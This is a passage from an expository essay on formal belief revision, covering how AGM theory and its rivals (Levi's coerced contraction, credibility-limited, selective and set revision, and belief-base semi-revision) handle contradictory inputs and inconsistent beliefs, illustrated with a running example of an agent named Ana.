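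In routine expansion, she adopts a procedure in advance, such as consulting maps or asking an expert, and accepts whatever it delivers. Even reliable procedures sometimes err. If K contains m and the map shows ¬m, Ana expands by ¬m and lands in K⊥ without having broken any rule. Levi then requires a "coerced contraction", which can go three ways:

- Ana blames the map. She returns to K and stops believing that the map is reliable.
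- Ana blames her old belief. She contracts K by m and then adds ¬m.
- Ana trusts neither, and keeps only what she would have believed in both of the other cases. If accepting the map would have left her with j, she now believes j and has no opinion on c or m.

AGM revision allows only the result in which Ana blames her old belief, since the success postulate does not let her doubt the map.

Choosing among the three requires reasons, and Ana has to find them while she believes everything. Olsson objects to Levi that any rational way out would have to start from her current beliefs, which by Levi's own account are useless for inquiry. Gärdenfors called this state "epistemic hell". Levi (2003), in *Contracting from epistemic hell is routine*, conceded that leaving it cannot be a deliberate decision, but argued that it can be a routine the agent designs while her beliefs are still consistent.

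Levi has a good case that nobody should stay in K⊥, but his routine for leaving it can work only if the agent's state includes more than her belief set. Tamminga observes that Levi's agent apparently still remembers which belief set she came from and how much she valued the information in it, and asks, "How inconsistent is an inconsistent corpus?" ("Corpus" is Levi's term for a belief set.) Every way out on Levi's list refers to K and to the map, and nobody can reconstruct either from K⊥.

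### Should there be a way out at all?

Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, see the opposite fault in AGM. They object to its requirement that an agent who believes everything must be able to recover consistent beliefs when she learns something consistent, which she cannot do in their own models.

Their agent starts with a plausibility measure over possible histories of the world, including the observations she might make. When she observes something, she discards the histories that don't fit and leaves the relative plausibility of the others unchanged. This is conditioning, as in probability theory. She believes p if p is more plausible than ¬p among the histories still open to her, or if those histories taken together have the lowest possible plausibility, the value of the impossible. The rest follows in two steps:

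1. A contradiction is true in no history, so it can't be more plausible than anything. She can believe one only if all the histories still open to her together have the lowest value.
2. A part of a set is never more plausible than the whole. After any further observation the remaining histories still have the lowest value, and she still believes everything.

Friedman and Halpern could have changed their models to let an agent recover from inconsistent beliefs, but they consider it a defect that AGM requires this. An agent who believes everything regards every possibility as completely implausible. To recover, she also needs a ranking of those possibilities, and Friedman and Halpern find it hard to see how she could have one.

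The objection depends on tying belief to plausibility, as Friedman and Halpern do when they define belief as truth in the most plausible situations. Any ranking that contains at least one world then yields consistent beliefs. Grove's spheres avoid the conflict because the worlds outside the empty innermost sphere keep their ranking. Craig Boutilier's 1992 representation theorem also avoids it, because it guarantees a ranking that gives the result of every revision, but not that the top-ranked worlds are the ones that fit K. They are when K is consistent, but no world fits K⊥. Both solutions are formally sound, but neither ties the ranking at K⊥ to the agent's beliefs.

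In Friedman and Halpern's revision models, no agent gets stuck with inconsistent beliefs, because every observation is true and the facts under discussion do not change. Ana, for example, could not see both ¬m on a map and m in an atlas. Friedman and Halpern assign the inconsistent belief set by convention to states that no agent reaches. Levi's agents need a way out of inconsistency because their sources make mistakes.

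Friedman and Halpern count AGM's ability to handle p, then ¬p, then p again as a strength. They add, correctly, that this has nothing to do with escaping from an inconsistent belief set. Ana's beliefs stay consistent when she revises by the map and then by the atlas. She needs to escape from inconsistency only if she accepts a contradiction, expands where she should have revised, or starts out inconsistent.

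### The preface paradox

Levi, Friedman and Halpern all assume that an inconsistent agent has gone wrong somewhere. The best-known argument against this assumption is in *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson 1965), published by one of AGM's founders twenty years before the theory appeared. Makinson imagines an author who has good reason to believe each of the statements s₁, …, sₙ in a new book. The author has written similar books before and later found errors in all of them, so it seems reasonable to admit in the preface that this book contains an error too, which means believing ¬(s₁ ∧ … ∧ sₙ). Each of the author's beliefs is then justified, although they cannot all be true.

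If a book contains 300 independent statements, each 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A preface saying that at least one is false is then about 95 per cent likely to be right, so the author has strong evidence for every statement in the book and for the preface. To remove the inconsistency, the author would have to give up something well supported, with no indication of which statement is false.

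One can deny that the author's beliefs are inconsistent. Jacquette does this in *Logic of the Preface Paradox* by indexing the two claims so that they no longer contradict each other. On Levi's view, a believed sentence has probability 1, so an author who allows a 1 per cent chance of error in each statement does not fully believe any of them. The statements are well-supported hypotheses, and nothing is wrong with having a set of hypotheses that cannot all be true.

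Levi, quoted by Olsson, also argues against inferring present error from past error. The judgement that earlier inquirers were wrong is itself one of our current beliefs, so anyone who concludes from it that current beliefs contain errors must explain why this one is exempt. That is a fair challenge to someone who says that some of her beliefs are false but can't say which. It has much less force against Makinson's author, whose evidence about the earlier books isn't part of the new book.

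So the paradox supports the claim that it can be rational to keep inconsistent beliefs, provided that belief requires less than certainty. It gives weaker support for replacing classical logic. The author's beliefs lead to the absurd belief set in two steps, first by joining all the statements and the preface into a single contradiction, and then by explosion. A paraconsistent logic blocks explosion, but if it still lets the author join beliefs, the author believes that everything in the book is true and that something in it is false. Hardly any author believes that. Tanaka uses the paradox against AGM but keeps belief sets closed under logical consequence, including conjunction, so this problem remains.

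In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), Makinson himself blames the rule that lets one conjoin conclusions, which he treats as unreliable in such cases. He also accepts that inconsistent belief can be rational and gives criteria for when it is reasonable to keep an inconsistent set of beliefs.

### Inconsistent theories in science

Graham Priest, a leading defender of paraconsistent logic, prefers an example from physics, Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, which he discusses in his Stanford Encyclopedia entry on paraconsistent logic (quoted in the blog post *Paraconsistency?*, 2021). In Bohr's theory, electrons orbit the nucleus without radiating energy. But Maxwell's equations, which Priest counts as an integral part of the theory, imply that an orbiting electron must radiate because it is accelerating. Yet physicists did not infer whatever they liked about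 electrons from this contradiction. Bueno and Vickers, in *Is Science Inconsistent?*, mention other standard cases, among them the early calculus, the classical theory of the electron, and the difficulty of reconciling general relativity with quantum theory.

For Priest, consistency is only one of several marks of a rational theory. As Tanaka reports, the others include explanatory power, fruitfulness, unifying power and freedom from ad hoc assumptions. An inconsistent theory might do so well on these that accepting it is the rational choice. But this argument works only if we first replace classical logic. Under classical logic, an inconsistent theory implies every rival explanation along with its own, so it explains nothing, and Levi would be right to reject it whatever weight one gives to consistency.

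Bueno and da Costa (2007), in *Quasi-truth, paraconsistency, and the foundations of science*, defend the weaker claim that it is rational to entertain inconsistent theories if one takes scientific theories to be only quasi-true (roughly, adequate within a limited domain) and uses a paraconsistent logic. But entertaining a theory is different from believing it. A physicist who thinks that Bohr's theory works for hydrogen has a consistent belief about an inconsistent theory, and AGM can represent that belief.

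The historical cases are also disputed. Davey (2014), in *Can good science be logically inconsistent?*, argues that nobody has yet formulated a claim about inconsistent science that is interesting and plausible, breaks with tradition, and is supported by the usual case studies. Vickers (2014), in *Theory flexibility and inconsistency in science*, thinks that whether a theory is inconsistent is a bad question, or at least an unimportant one. The answer often depends on what one includes in the theory. Bohr's theory of the atom is inconsistent if it includes Maxwell's equations without restriction, but need not be if it includes them only for the situations in which physicists applied them. The case is good evidence that people can reason selectively from conflicting premises, but poor evidence that they believed all of those premises at once.

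Priest goes further than the historical cases require, since he holds that some contradictions are true. His main example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is false". If it is true, then it is false, because that is what it states. If it is false, then what it states is correct, so it is true. Someone who concludes that it is both has a contradictory belief that no further evidence should remove. Few philosophers accept this conclusion, and the case for tolerating inconsistency doesn't depend on it. Tanaka stresses that people can have inconsistent beliefs without believing in true contradictions.

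### Beliefs from many sources

Inconsistent beliefs may be worth representing even if it is irrational to keep them for ever. Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez consider an agent who has gathered beliefs from many places, for example by compiling a body of knowledge from the internet. They expect such collections usually to be inconsistent. The agent could repair every conflict immediately, but that would require arbitrary choices, and the repaired set would no longer show what the agent had gathered. Alternatively, the agent could keep the conflicting beliefs until new information settles the conflicts, and meanwhile draw sensible conclusions about everything else.

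So when their agent who believes p ∧ ¬p ∧ q ∧ r learns ¬q, they would prefer that she come to believe p ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬q ∧ r, which changes q and leaves the rest alone. AGM requires her to settle the question of p as well, so they design revision operators that do not.

Levi could answer that the choices need not be arbitrary, since the agent can always suspend judgement. Suppose a letter states j, c and ¬m, and Ana has no reason to trust any one of these more than the others. She can keep any two of them, which leaves her with situation 1, 2 or 3. If she keeps only what these three situations have in common, she believes that exactly two of the letter's statements are true and has no view on which two. This response is sensible and treats the statements symmetrically, but she no longer believes any of the three, although at least two of them may be correct. Her beliefs also do not include the fact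 that a letter asserted them. If a second letter later confirms j, she may want to know that she has now heard it twice.

*The cost of consistency* (2015) argues that this loss puts two of AGM's principles in conflict, since the theory requires agents to be consistent and to give up as little information as possible. AGM theorists can reply that they rank consistency above preserving information. But they need a reason for that ranking, and Levi's reason, that an inconsistent belief set is useless, holds only if a contradiction entails everything. Johnston's *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning* (2022) defends the opposite ranking, arguing that it is generally better to draw on an inconsistent belief state than to force the whole of it into consistency.

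Tanaka argues that a logical framework for belief change should not settle in advance whether people's beliefs are consistent, because that is an empirical matter. But AGM is a theory of how beliefs ought to change, and a norm can stand even if people often violate it. The argument from many sources is stronger because it concerns what the agent ought to do next. Someone with an unresolved conflict about p still has to respond to news about q, and the revision AGM prescribes takes no account of anything she had reason to believe before.

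Even if this is a fault, it may not lie in the postulates. Carrara, Fazio and Pra Baldi (2022), in *Paraconsistent Belief Revision*, find nothing intrinsic to the AGM framework that prevents it from modelling contradictory beliefs without triviality, once one generalises it beyond classical logic. But this means giving up the 1985 theory's assumption that Cn includes classical logic.

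## Can the agent refuse or trim a contradictory input?

Under success and closure, an agent that receives a contradictory input ends up believing every sentence. The least disruptive way to prevent this is to give up success and let the agent reject some inputs. Logicians call this non-prioritised belief change, because new information no longer takes automatic priority over old beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers readers to the 2026 book *Non-prioritized Belief Change* by Fermé, Garapa and Reis for an overview of the field. The proposals below all keep classical logic, so K⊥ is still the only inconsistent belief set, and they are meant to keep the agent from reaching it.

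### Refusing the input

The main reason for giving up success was to let an agent reject implausible inputs, rather than contradictory ones. In *Revising the AGM Postulates*, Fermé (1999) imagines one friend who says he is having lunch with his father and another who says he is having lunch with King Gustav. Most people would believe only the first, although each statement is consistent. A theory that lets an agent reject the second can also let her reject a contradiction.

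In screened revision, which Makinson proposed in 1997, the agent has a set X of potential core beliefs that are immune to revision. The ones she currently holds form the set X ∩ K. If an input p is consistent with X ∩ K, she revises K by p without giving up anything in X ∩ K. Otherwise she leaves K as it is.

Suppose Ana has seen John's Portuguese passport, so X = {j}. She can accept the map's ¬m because j and ¬m are both true in situation 2. She must keep j, so she gives up c. If a neighbour tells her ¬j, she ignores it. She also ignores a letter that states j ∧ ¬j, and would even if X were empty, because no set is consistent with a contradiction.

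Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, generalise this idea. They start with an AGM revision * and a set C of credible sentences. Writing K ⊛ p for a revision that may leave p out, their definition is:

- K ⊛ p = K * p if p is in C
- K ⊛ p = K otherwise

The definition alone allows C to contain ⊥, in which case K ⊛ ⊥ = K⊥, as before. Hansson and colleagues therefore consider further conditions on C, including element consistency, which bars contradictions from C. They prove that, for a consistent K, element consistency corresponds exactly to strong consistency, the postulate that K ⊛ p is consistent for every p.

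Another condition, single-sentence closure, requires that whatever follows from a credible sentence also be credible. Since everything follows from a contradiction, an agent who meets this condition and finds one contradiction credible must find every sentence credible, and her revisions are then ordinary AGM revisions. Hansson and colleagues rightly do not require C as a whole to be closed under consequence, since Ana may find m credible and ¬m credible, depending on who tells her, without finding m ∧ ¬m credible.

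If C satisfies both conditions, and a disjunction is credible only when at least one of its parts is, we can describe C more simply using a set of credible possible worlds. A sentence is credible exactly when it is true in at least one of these worlds. This excludes contradictions without a special rule, since they are true in no world.

The same idea works with Grove's spheres if the outermost sphere no longer has to contain every world. Suppose Ana's outermost sphere is {1, 2, 3, 5}, so she does not take situation 4 seriously. She rejects ¬j ∧ m, which is true only in situation 4, and keeps K. She likewise rejects j ∧ ¬j, because no world in her spheres makes it true.

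An agent who refuses contradictory input violates the subexpansion postulate as well as success, unless she has an opinion on everything. Suppose Ana rejects ⊥ and keeps K, which is consistent, and suppose she has no opinion on some sentence q. By subexpansion, if ¬q is not in K ⊛ ⊥, then (K ⊛ ⊥) + q must be part of K ⊛ (⊥ ∧ q). The left side is K + q. The right side is K, because ⊥ ∧ q is also a contradiction and Ana rejects it too. So q would already have to be in K, but Ana has no opinion on q. Hansson and colleagues replace subexpansion with a guarded version that applies only when the agent accepts the first input. Their counterexample to the original postulate uses a consistent sentence, a report of a living dinosaur in Australia. Someone who rejects the report can also reject the report joined with a claim about an ancient species of tree, even if she has no opinion about the tree.

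### Contradictions with probability zero

Hansson (2023), in *A Basis for AGM Revision in Bayesian Probability Revision*, reaches a similar result from probability theory. In the standard Bayesian account, an agent who learns p gives it probability 1, and no later evidence can lower that, so the agent never loses a full belief. Hansson avoids this by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. The agent fully believes a sentence if its probability is 1 or infinitesimally less than 1.

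When she learns p, she gives nearly all the probability to p and a tiny remainder δ, which is zero or infinitesimal, to ¬p. If P is her old probability function and P(p) is neither 0 nor 1, the new one is

P′(q) = (1 − δ) · P(p ∧ q)/P(p) + δ · P(¬p ∧ q)/P(¬p).

If P(p) is 0 or 1, nothing changes.

Ana's plausibility ordering translates directly into probabilities. Let ε be infinitesimal. Situation 2 has probability ε, situations 3 and 5 have ε² each, situation 4 has ε³, and situation 1 has the rest. Before she sees the map, ¬m has probability ε + 2ε². Situation 2's share of that is 1/(1 + 2ε), which is infinitesimally close to 1, so on learning ¬m she believes j and gives up c, as she did with her spheres. If δ is above 0, situation 1 keeps almost all of δ, so she can return to her original beliefs when the atlas later shows m.

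A contradiction has probability 0 under every probability function, so conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. Hansson stipulates that the probabilities stay as they were in this case, so revising by a contradiction changes nothing. Probability theory rules out the inconsistent belief set K⊥ without this stipulation, since no probability function can give ⊥ a probability near 1.

Hansson also defines consistent AGM, a minimal repair of AGM in which K * p is unchanged for every consistent p and K * ⊥ = K. It is the special case of the probability model in which only contradictions have probability 0. If other sentences also have probability 0, the agent rejects them too, as she does in credibility-limited revision. Hansson argues that believing everything in response to a contradiction is certainly not rational, and that rejecting the input is much more rational. This seems right for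 an isolated contradiction, since j ∧ ¬j as a whole could not be worth accepting and Ana loses nothing by ignoring it.

Brewka, in *Declarative Representation of Revision Strategies*, gets the same result without a separate decision about whether to accept the input. The agent's epistemic state is a finite list of named sentences, some of which state which others are more reliable. To revise, she adds the new sentence to the list under a new name. To determine her beliefs, she takes the maximal consistent subsets of the list and discards those that conflict with the reliability information. She keeps what the remaining subsets have in common, which may tell her more about reliability, and repeats the procedure until nothing changes. A contradictory sentence belongs to no consistent subset, so adding it "has no effect whatsoever" on her beliefs.

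The method also deals with conflicting witnesses. In one of Brewka's examples, Peter tells you that your girlfriend Anne had dinner with John, and Anne says that she was at home. You have no reason to trust one over the other, so you suspend judgement, whereas an AGM agent would have to believe whoever spoke last. Then you learn that Anne has a twin sister, Mary, who is seeing John. This makes Peter's report less reliable, so you believe Anne.

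Closure is the only one of the eight postulates that holds without qualification in Brewka's model. This need not be a defect, as the failure of inclusion shows. An agent whose list contains both p and ¬p, with no information about which is more reliable, believes neither. If she then learns that the first entry is more reliable, she comes to believe p, although p does not follow from her old beliefs together with the new sentence. A drawback of the method is that the list grows with every input, and Brewka leaves open when an agent may forget something.

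### Accepting part of a contradiction

An agent who refuses a sentence refuses all of it. Let s be "the bus to Massaguassú runs on Sundays", and suppose a letter contains the single sentence s ∧ m ∧ ¬m. Ana might want to ignore the contradiction about Portugal and still learn about the bus.

Selective revision, which Fermé and Hansson developed, lets the agent accept part of an input. A function f turns the input p into another sentence, and the agent revises by that sentence: K ⊛ p = K * f(p). In the intended cases f(p) follows from p, so the agent accepts nothing that was not in the input. For example, she might reduce "a dinosaur broke the window" to "something broke the window".

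For contradictions this safeguard rules nothing out, because everything follows from them. The function f may turn s ∧ m ∧ ¬m into s, but also into ¬s or "the moon is made of glass". A second natural requirement, extensionality, is that f treat logically equivalent sentences alike, so it must treat all contradictions alike. If it turns s ∧ m ∧ ¬m into s, it also turns ¬s ∧ m ∧ ¬m into s, and a letter denying that the bus runs on Sundays would convince Ana that it does. Only a tautology avoids such results. Revising a consistent K by a tautology changes nothing, so trimming a contradiction has the same effect as refusing it.

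Fermé's representation theorems require f(p) to be consistent when p is, but not when p is contradictory. So f may leave ⊥ unchanged, and the agent then believes everything.

Fermé also uses a contradiction to show that three attractive conditions on f cannot all hold, unless K is inconsistent or already settles every question:

- f(p) is never a contradiction.
- If p is compatible with K, then f(p) is equivalent to p.
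- If p implies q, then f(p) implies f(q).

Suppose the agent has no opinion on a sentence q. Both q and ¬q are then compatible with K, so f leaves both unchanged. Since q ∧ ¬q implies both, the third condition requires f(q ∧ ¬q) to imply both. That makes f(q ∧ ¬q) a contradiction, which the first condition forbids. An agent who wants to stay consistent and open to compatible news should therefore drop the third condition.

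A function that extracts s from the letter must therefore depend on the letter's wording. It could split the sentence at each "and", then drop the parts that clash. This violates extensionality, but for a good reason, because the writer made a claim about the bus and two claims about Portugal. If the division into claims matters, it makes more sense to give the agent the claims separately.

### Revising by a set of sentences

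*Parallel Belief Revision* (Delgrande and Jin, 2012) separates claims for a different reason. Suppose you learn that Alice and Bob both went to a party (a ∧ b), and later that Alice did not go. In the major theories of repeated revision, you then stop believing that Bob went, because the new input contradicts the conjunction. Delgrande and Jin treat the set {a, b} as a different input from a ∧ b. The set represents two pieces of information, and if one turns out to be false, you normally keep the other.

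Previous accounts of revision by a set required the agent to believe every member, so an inconsistent set still led to K⊥. Delgrande, in *Revising by an Inconsistent Set of Formulas*, drops this requirement. The agent would accept each sentence in a finite set S by itself, but treats them as candidates when they conflict. She proceeds in three steps:

1. She finds the maximal consistent subsets of S, written Con(S). These are the consistent subsets to which she cannot add another member of S without a contradiction.
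2. She considers every world in which all the members of at least one of these subsets are true.
3. She believes whatever holds in the most plausible of these worlds.

If ⋁Con(S) is the sentence that is true exactly when all members of at least one maximal consistent subset of S are true, then [K * S] = min([⋁Con(S)], ≤K). When S is consistent, its only maximal consistent subset is S itself, so this is ordinary revision.

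Suppose the reports are that Alice went to the party, that Bob went, and that Bob did not go, so S = {a, b, ¬b}. The maximal consistent subsets are {a, b} and {a, ¬b}. The outcome depends on how plausible the agent finds each subset, given what she already believes.

| Most plausible worlds in which Alice went | Beliefs after revising by {a, b, ¬b} |
|---|---|
| Bob went too | a and b |
| Bob stayed away | a and ¬b |
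| Some of each, equally plausible | a, with no opinion on b |

She accepts a in every case, since nothing else in the set contradicts it. Because (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ ¬b) is equivalent to a, revising by {a, b, ¬b} gives the same beliefs as revising by a alone. The two reports about Bob cancel out, so she believes about him what she would have believed without them.

In other cases the conflicting sentences still carry information. The letter that states j, c and ¬m, for which AGM had no rule, has three maximal consistent subsets. Each contains two of the sentences, and they correspond to situations 1, 2 and 3. If Ana already believes K, situation 1 is the most plausible, so she keeps her beliefs and rejects ¬m. Someone who finds all three equally plausible comes to believe that exactly two of the statements are true. Levi could recommend this suspension of judgement, and here it follows from a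 general rule.

Delgrande's postulates adapt the AGM postulates. In the table, S′ ranges over the members of Con(S), and ⋂(K + S′) contains the sentences the agent would believe whichever member she added to K.

| Postulate | Condition |
|---|---|
| Closure | K * S is a belief set. |
| Success | ⋁Con(S) ∈ K * S |
| Inclusion | K * S ⊆ ⋂(K + S′) |
| Vacuity | If K + ⋁Con(S) is consistent, then ⋂(K + S′) ⊆ K * S. |
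| Consistency | K * S is inconsistent only if every member of S is a contradiction. |
| Extensionality | S₁ and S₂ give the same result if they are consistent and equivalent, or if each member of one is equivalent to a member of the other. |
| Superexpansion | If S₁ is consistent, then K * (S₁ ∪ S₂) ⊆ (K * S₁) + S₂. |
| Subexpansion | If S₁ is consistent, and S₂ is consistent with K * S₁, then (K * S₁) + S₂ ⊆ K * (S₁ ∪ S₂). |

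Under inclusion and vacuity, an agent's old beliefs can determine which part of a contradictory input she accepts. If she believes only a and its consequences and then receives {a ∧ b, ¬a ∧ ¬b}, she adopts a ∧ b, the only one of the two consistent with her beliefs. Delgrande proves that an operation satisfies all these postulates if and only if some faithful assignment produces it by the min formula. The assignment attaches an ordering to the agent's whole epistemic state instead of her belief set, so two agents with the same beliefs may have different orderings.

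### What the set approach leaves unsettled

Delgrande's agent no longer has to believe each thing she is told, only that one of the maximal consistent subsets of what she is told is true. Delgrande argues that if the world does not change, the order of the reports should not matter, so an agent who learns p and then q should revise by {p, q}. When Ana sees the map and then the atlas, she revises K by {¬m, m}. The maximal consistent subsets are {¬m} and {m}, one of which must be true, so she learns nothing from the set and returns to K. Under AGM, she could also have ended up in situation 4.

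But a single contrary report is then enough to cancel any other, leaving the agent with her original view. Ten maps that contradict one atlas count no more than one map would, since a set cannot contain the same sentence ten times. Delgrande acknowledges that some reports are more reliable than others, but leaves open how to combine their reliability with the agent's plausibility ordering. Recomputing the result whenever a report arrives also takes a lot of computation, so Delgrande suggests that the agent occasionally adopt the current result as her new state and start a fresh set. The order of arrival then matters again, because sentences in a later set override those in an earlier one.

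The result also depends on how the information is divided into sentences. Suppose the reports are {a ∧ b, ¬b} instead of {a, b, ¬b}. The maximal consistent subsets are now {a ∧ b} and {¬b}. If the agent thinks it most plausible that neither Alice nor Bob went to the party, she chooses {¬b} and still believes that Alice stayed away, whereas with three separate sentences she would have accepted that Alice went. The two sets are logically equivalent, but the extensionality postulate does not cover them, and neither the postulates nor the ordering determines which division is right.

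Revising by {j, ¬j} leaves Ana's beliefs unchanged, and revising by {a, j ∧ ¬j} is the same as revising by a. But if she revises by {j ∧ ¬j}, she believes everything, just as in AGM. When every member of S is a contradiction, the only maximal consistent subset is the empty set. By the usual convention, a conjunction of no sentences is a tautology, so the formula would leave K unchanged. Delgrande instead sets the conjunction to ⊥ in this case, and admits that the choice is arbitrary. This stays closer to AGM and simplifies the representation theorem, but an agent could equally well reject such a set.

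### Agents who already believe everything

An agent who starts with consistent beliefs never reaches K⊥ in consistent AGM, or in credibility-limited revision with element consistency, because each step returns either the old beliefs or a new consistent set. Refusal does little for an agent already in K⊥, since if she rejects an input she keeps her beliefs and so still believes everything. AGM at least guarantees that revising by any consistent sentence will make her beliefs consistent. Hansson and colleagues prove their theorems only for consistent K, and Hansson's consistent AGM has the same restriction. *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (Sauerwald, Kern-Isberner and Beierle, 2021) describes a version of credibility-limited revision for epistemic states, whose representation theorem also assumes that every state has consistent beliefs.

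Makinson's screened revision does somewhat better. An agent in K⊥ believes everything, including all her potential core beliefs. If those core beliefs are consistent with one another and with the input, she accepts the input and keeps them. If they are inconsistent with one another, no input passes the screen.

Delgrande's method can help the agent described by Schwind and colleagues, who collected p, ¬p, q and r from many sources, provided that she treats them as inputs and not as beliefs. Suppose she starts with no opinions and revises by {p, ¬p, q, r}. Both maximal consistent subsets contain q and r, so she believes these, and her ordering determines what she believes about p. Now she learns ¬q. Delgrande combines the set postulates with one from parallel revision, under which an agent who finds that some members of a set are false keeps the others where logic allows. She therefore believes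 ¬q and still believes r. This is the result Schwind and colleagues wanted, except that she does not hold contradictory beliefs about p. The method works only because she received the four sentences separately, since she could not recover them from K⊥ alone.

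## Can an agent store contradictory sentences and repair them later?

Delgrande's agent can recover from a conflict because the reports reached her as separate sentences. A belief base also keeps sentences separate, but within the agent's own beliefs. It is a set of sentences, not closed under consequence, that she holds in their own right, and her other beliefs are derived from them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* must also accept that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it. She has no separate reason to believe this, so if she changes her mind about Shakespeare, she gives it up too.

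Zhang (2018), in *Choice revision on belief bases*, connects bases with Levi's distinction between belief and commitment. On this reading, the base B contains what the agent actually believes, and Cn(B) contains what she is committed to believing. Wassermann (2010), in *On AGM for Non-Classical Logics*, notes that some authors use a base only as shorthand for a belief set. The methods below, however, depend on distinguishing the sentences in the base from those merely derived from it.

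There is only one inconsistent belief set, K⊥, but there are many inconsistent bases. For example, {p, ¬p, r} and {p, ¬p, s} both have the closure K⊥, so they are the same belief state in AGM. As bases they differ, because an agent with the first believes r and an agent with the second believes s. Each agent can repair the conflict over p without giving up that belief.

### Removing a sentence from a base

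Suppose Ana believes that today is Sunday (p), that if today is Sunday then the museum is closed (p → q), and that Pedro owns a boat (r). Her base is B = {p, p → q, r}. Then she walks past the museum and sees that it is open (¬q).

To accept this consistently, Ana has to stop believing q. She can't delete q itself, because it isn't in her base but follows from it. Instead, she has to remove other sentences until the base no longer implies q. There are two ways to choose which ones.

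One option is partial meet contraction, applied to B instead of a closed set. The largest subsets of B that do not imply q are {p, r} and {p → q, r}. A selection function picks one or both, and Ana keeps the sentences that appear in every selected subset, which leaves {p, r}, {p → q, r} or {r}.

The other, kernel contraction, starts from the smallest subsets that do imply q, called q-kernels. The only one here is {p, p → q}. An incision function picks at least one sentence from every kernel, and Ana gives up the sentences it picks. The belief r is in no kernel, so no incision function can pick it.

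In this example both methods allow the same three results. In general, every partial meet contraction on a base is a kernel contraction, but some kernel contractions are not partial meet contractions. Suppose someone's base holds "Alice went", "Alice or Bob went" and "both went or neither did", and she wants to stop believing that both went. Every kernel contains "both went or neither did", so giving up that sentence is enough. An incision function may also remove "Alice went", although this is unnecessary. She is then left with only "Alice or Bob went", which no selection of remainders can produce.

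Hansson proved a representation theorem for partial meet contraction on bases. Write x and y for arbitrary sentences, since p, q and r now have fixed meanings. An operation ÷ on a base B is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies four postulates:

| Postulate | Condition |
|---|---|
| Success | If x is not a logical truth, B ÷ x does not imply x. |
| Inclusion | B ÷ x ⊆ B |
| Relevance | If y is in B but not in B ÷ x, then some set B′ with B ÷ x ⊆ B′ ⊆ B does not imply x, although B′ ∪ {y} does. |
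| Uniformity | If exactly the same subsets of B imply x as imply y, then B ÷ x = B ÷ y. |

Relevance prevents needless losses, as recovery does for belief sets. Ana may give up a sentence only if it helps to imply q, and r never does. Recovery fails for bases, which is an advantage. The reader of the novel about Cleopatra has the base {she had a son, she had a daughter}. When he stops believing that she had a child, he gives up both sentences. When he later learns that she did have a child, he regains that belief but neither of the original sentences.

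The theorem also holds for logics much weaker than classical logic. According to Wassermann, it requires only that adding premises never removes a consequence, that every consequence follows from finitely many premises, and that the construction and the postulates use the same consequence operator.

### Accepting first and repairing afterwards

To add a sentence to a base, the agent simply puts it in, so B + x = B ∪ {x}. She can therefore revise in either order:

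- Internal revision: (B ÷ ¬x) + x. She makes room for x and then adds it, as in the Levi identity.
- External revision: (B + x) ÷ ¬x. She adds x, which may leave her with an inconsistent base, and then removes whatever implies ¬x.

Hansson (1993) argues in *Reversing the Levi identity* that external revision, which adds the new sentence before removing what conflicts with it, is an intuitively plausible way to change one's mind. Between the two steps, Ana believes both that the museum is closed and that it is open. With internal revision, she has no opinion on the matter between the steps. A version of external revision that removes the contradiction itself never needs the negation of the input, so, as Wassermann explains, it works in logics that cannot express the negation of every sentence.

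External revision by ¬q first gives Ana the base {p, p → q, r, ¬q}. The largest subsets that do not imply q are {p, r, ¬q} and {p → q, r, ¬q}, so she ends with one of these or with their intersection, {r, ¬q}. External revision always keeps the new sentence x. Adding x to a set that does not imply ¬x cannot make it imply ¬x, so every largest subset that does not imply ¬x contains x.

Consolidation repairs a base without protecting any particular sentence. It is contraction by ⊥, written B! = B ÷ ⊥, and it keeps what some selection of the largest consistent subsets have in common. In semi-revision, which Hansson (1997), in *Semi-revision*, developed, the agent adds the new sentence and then consolidates, so the result is (B + x)!. The new sentence then has to compete with the old ones. After Ana has added ¬q, her base has three largest consistent subsets:

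| Sentences she keeps | What she concludes |
|---|---|
| p, r, ¬q | It is Sunday, and she was wrong about the rule. |
| p → q, r, ¬q | The museum is open, so it is not Sunday. |
| p, p → q, r | The museum is closed, and she was wrong about what she saw. |

She can select one or more of these and keep the sentences they share, which gives seven possible outcomes. All seven contain r, because r is not in the only inconsistent kernel, {p, p → q, ¬q}.

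These options match Levi's three ways to escape contradiction. To choose among them, the agent needs a record of her old beliefs and of the new information. An inconsistent base keeps that record, but K⊥ does not.

Delaying the repair can also preserve a belief that an immediate repair would lose. Suppose Ana repairs her beliefs immediately and concludes that it is not Sunday, which leaves {p → q, r, ¬q}. A guard then tells her that the museum is closed after all and that the open door leads to the shop. External revision by q gives {p → q, r, q}, so she has no opinion on whether it is Sunday. If she had left the conflict alone until she met the guard, the only largest subset not implying ¬q would have been {p, p → q, r, q}, and she would still believe that it is Sunday.

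An agent with a belief base can also recover from a contradictory input. If Ana revises a consistent base B by ⊥, the result is B ∪ {⊥} whether she contracts or expands first, because contracting by a logical truth removes nothing. This base implies every sentence, as K⊥ does. But its only maximal consistent subset is B, so consolidation restores her original beliefs, whereas an AGM agent can't recover them from K⊥. Semi-revision by ⊥ combines the expansion and consolidation in one operation, so it leaves B unchanged.

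Zhang extends these methods to inputs made up of several sentences, and the agent may accept some and reject others. Because the sentences stay separate, revising by {x, ¬x} can give a different result from revising by {y, ¬y}, which is impossible in selective revision.

### Where the order of the steps matters

For one base and one input, internal and external revision allow the same outcomes, but they can differ when we compare an agent's responses to different inputs. Let s be "a notice on the door announces new Sunday hours", and suppose Ana sees that the museum is open and also sees the notice, so her input is ¬q ∧ s. She now has a good reason to give up the rule instead of her belief about what day it is.

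Internal revision might not let her act on it. If she sees only the open museum, she contracts B by q. If she also sees the notice, she contracts B by ¬(¬q ∧ s). The same subsets of B imply both sentences, namely those containing both p and p → q, so by uniformity she must give up the same old beliefs in both cases. If the open museum alone would have led her to conclude that it isn't Sunday, she must conclude the same when she also sees the notice.

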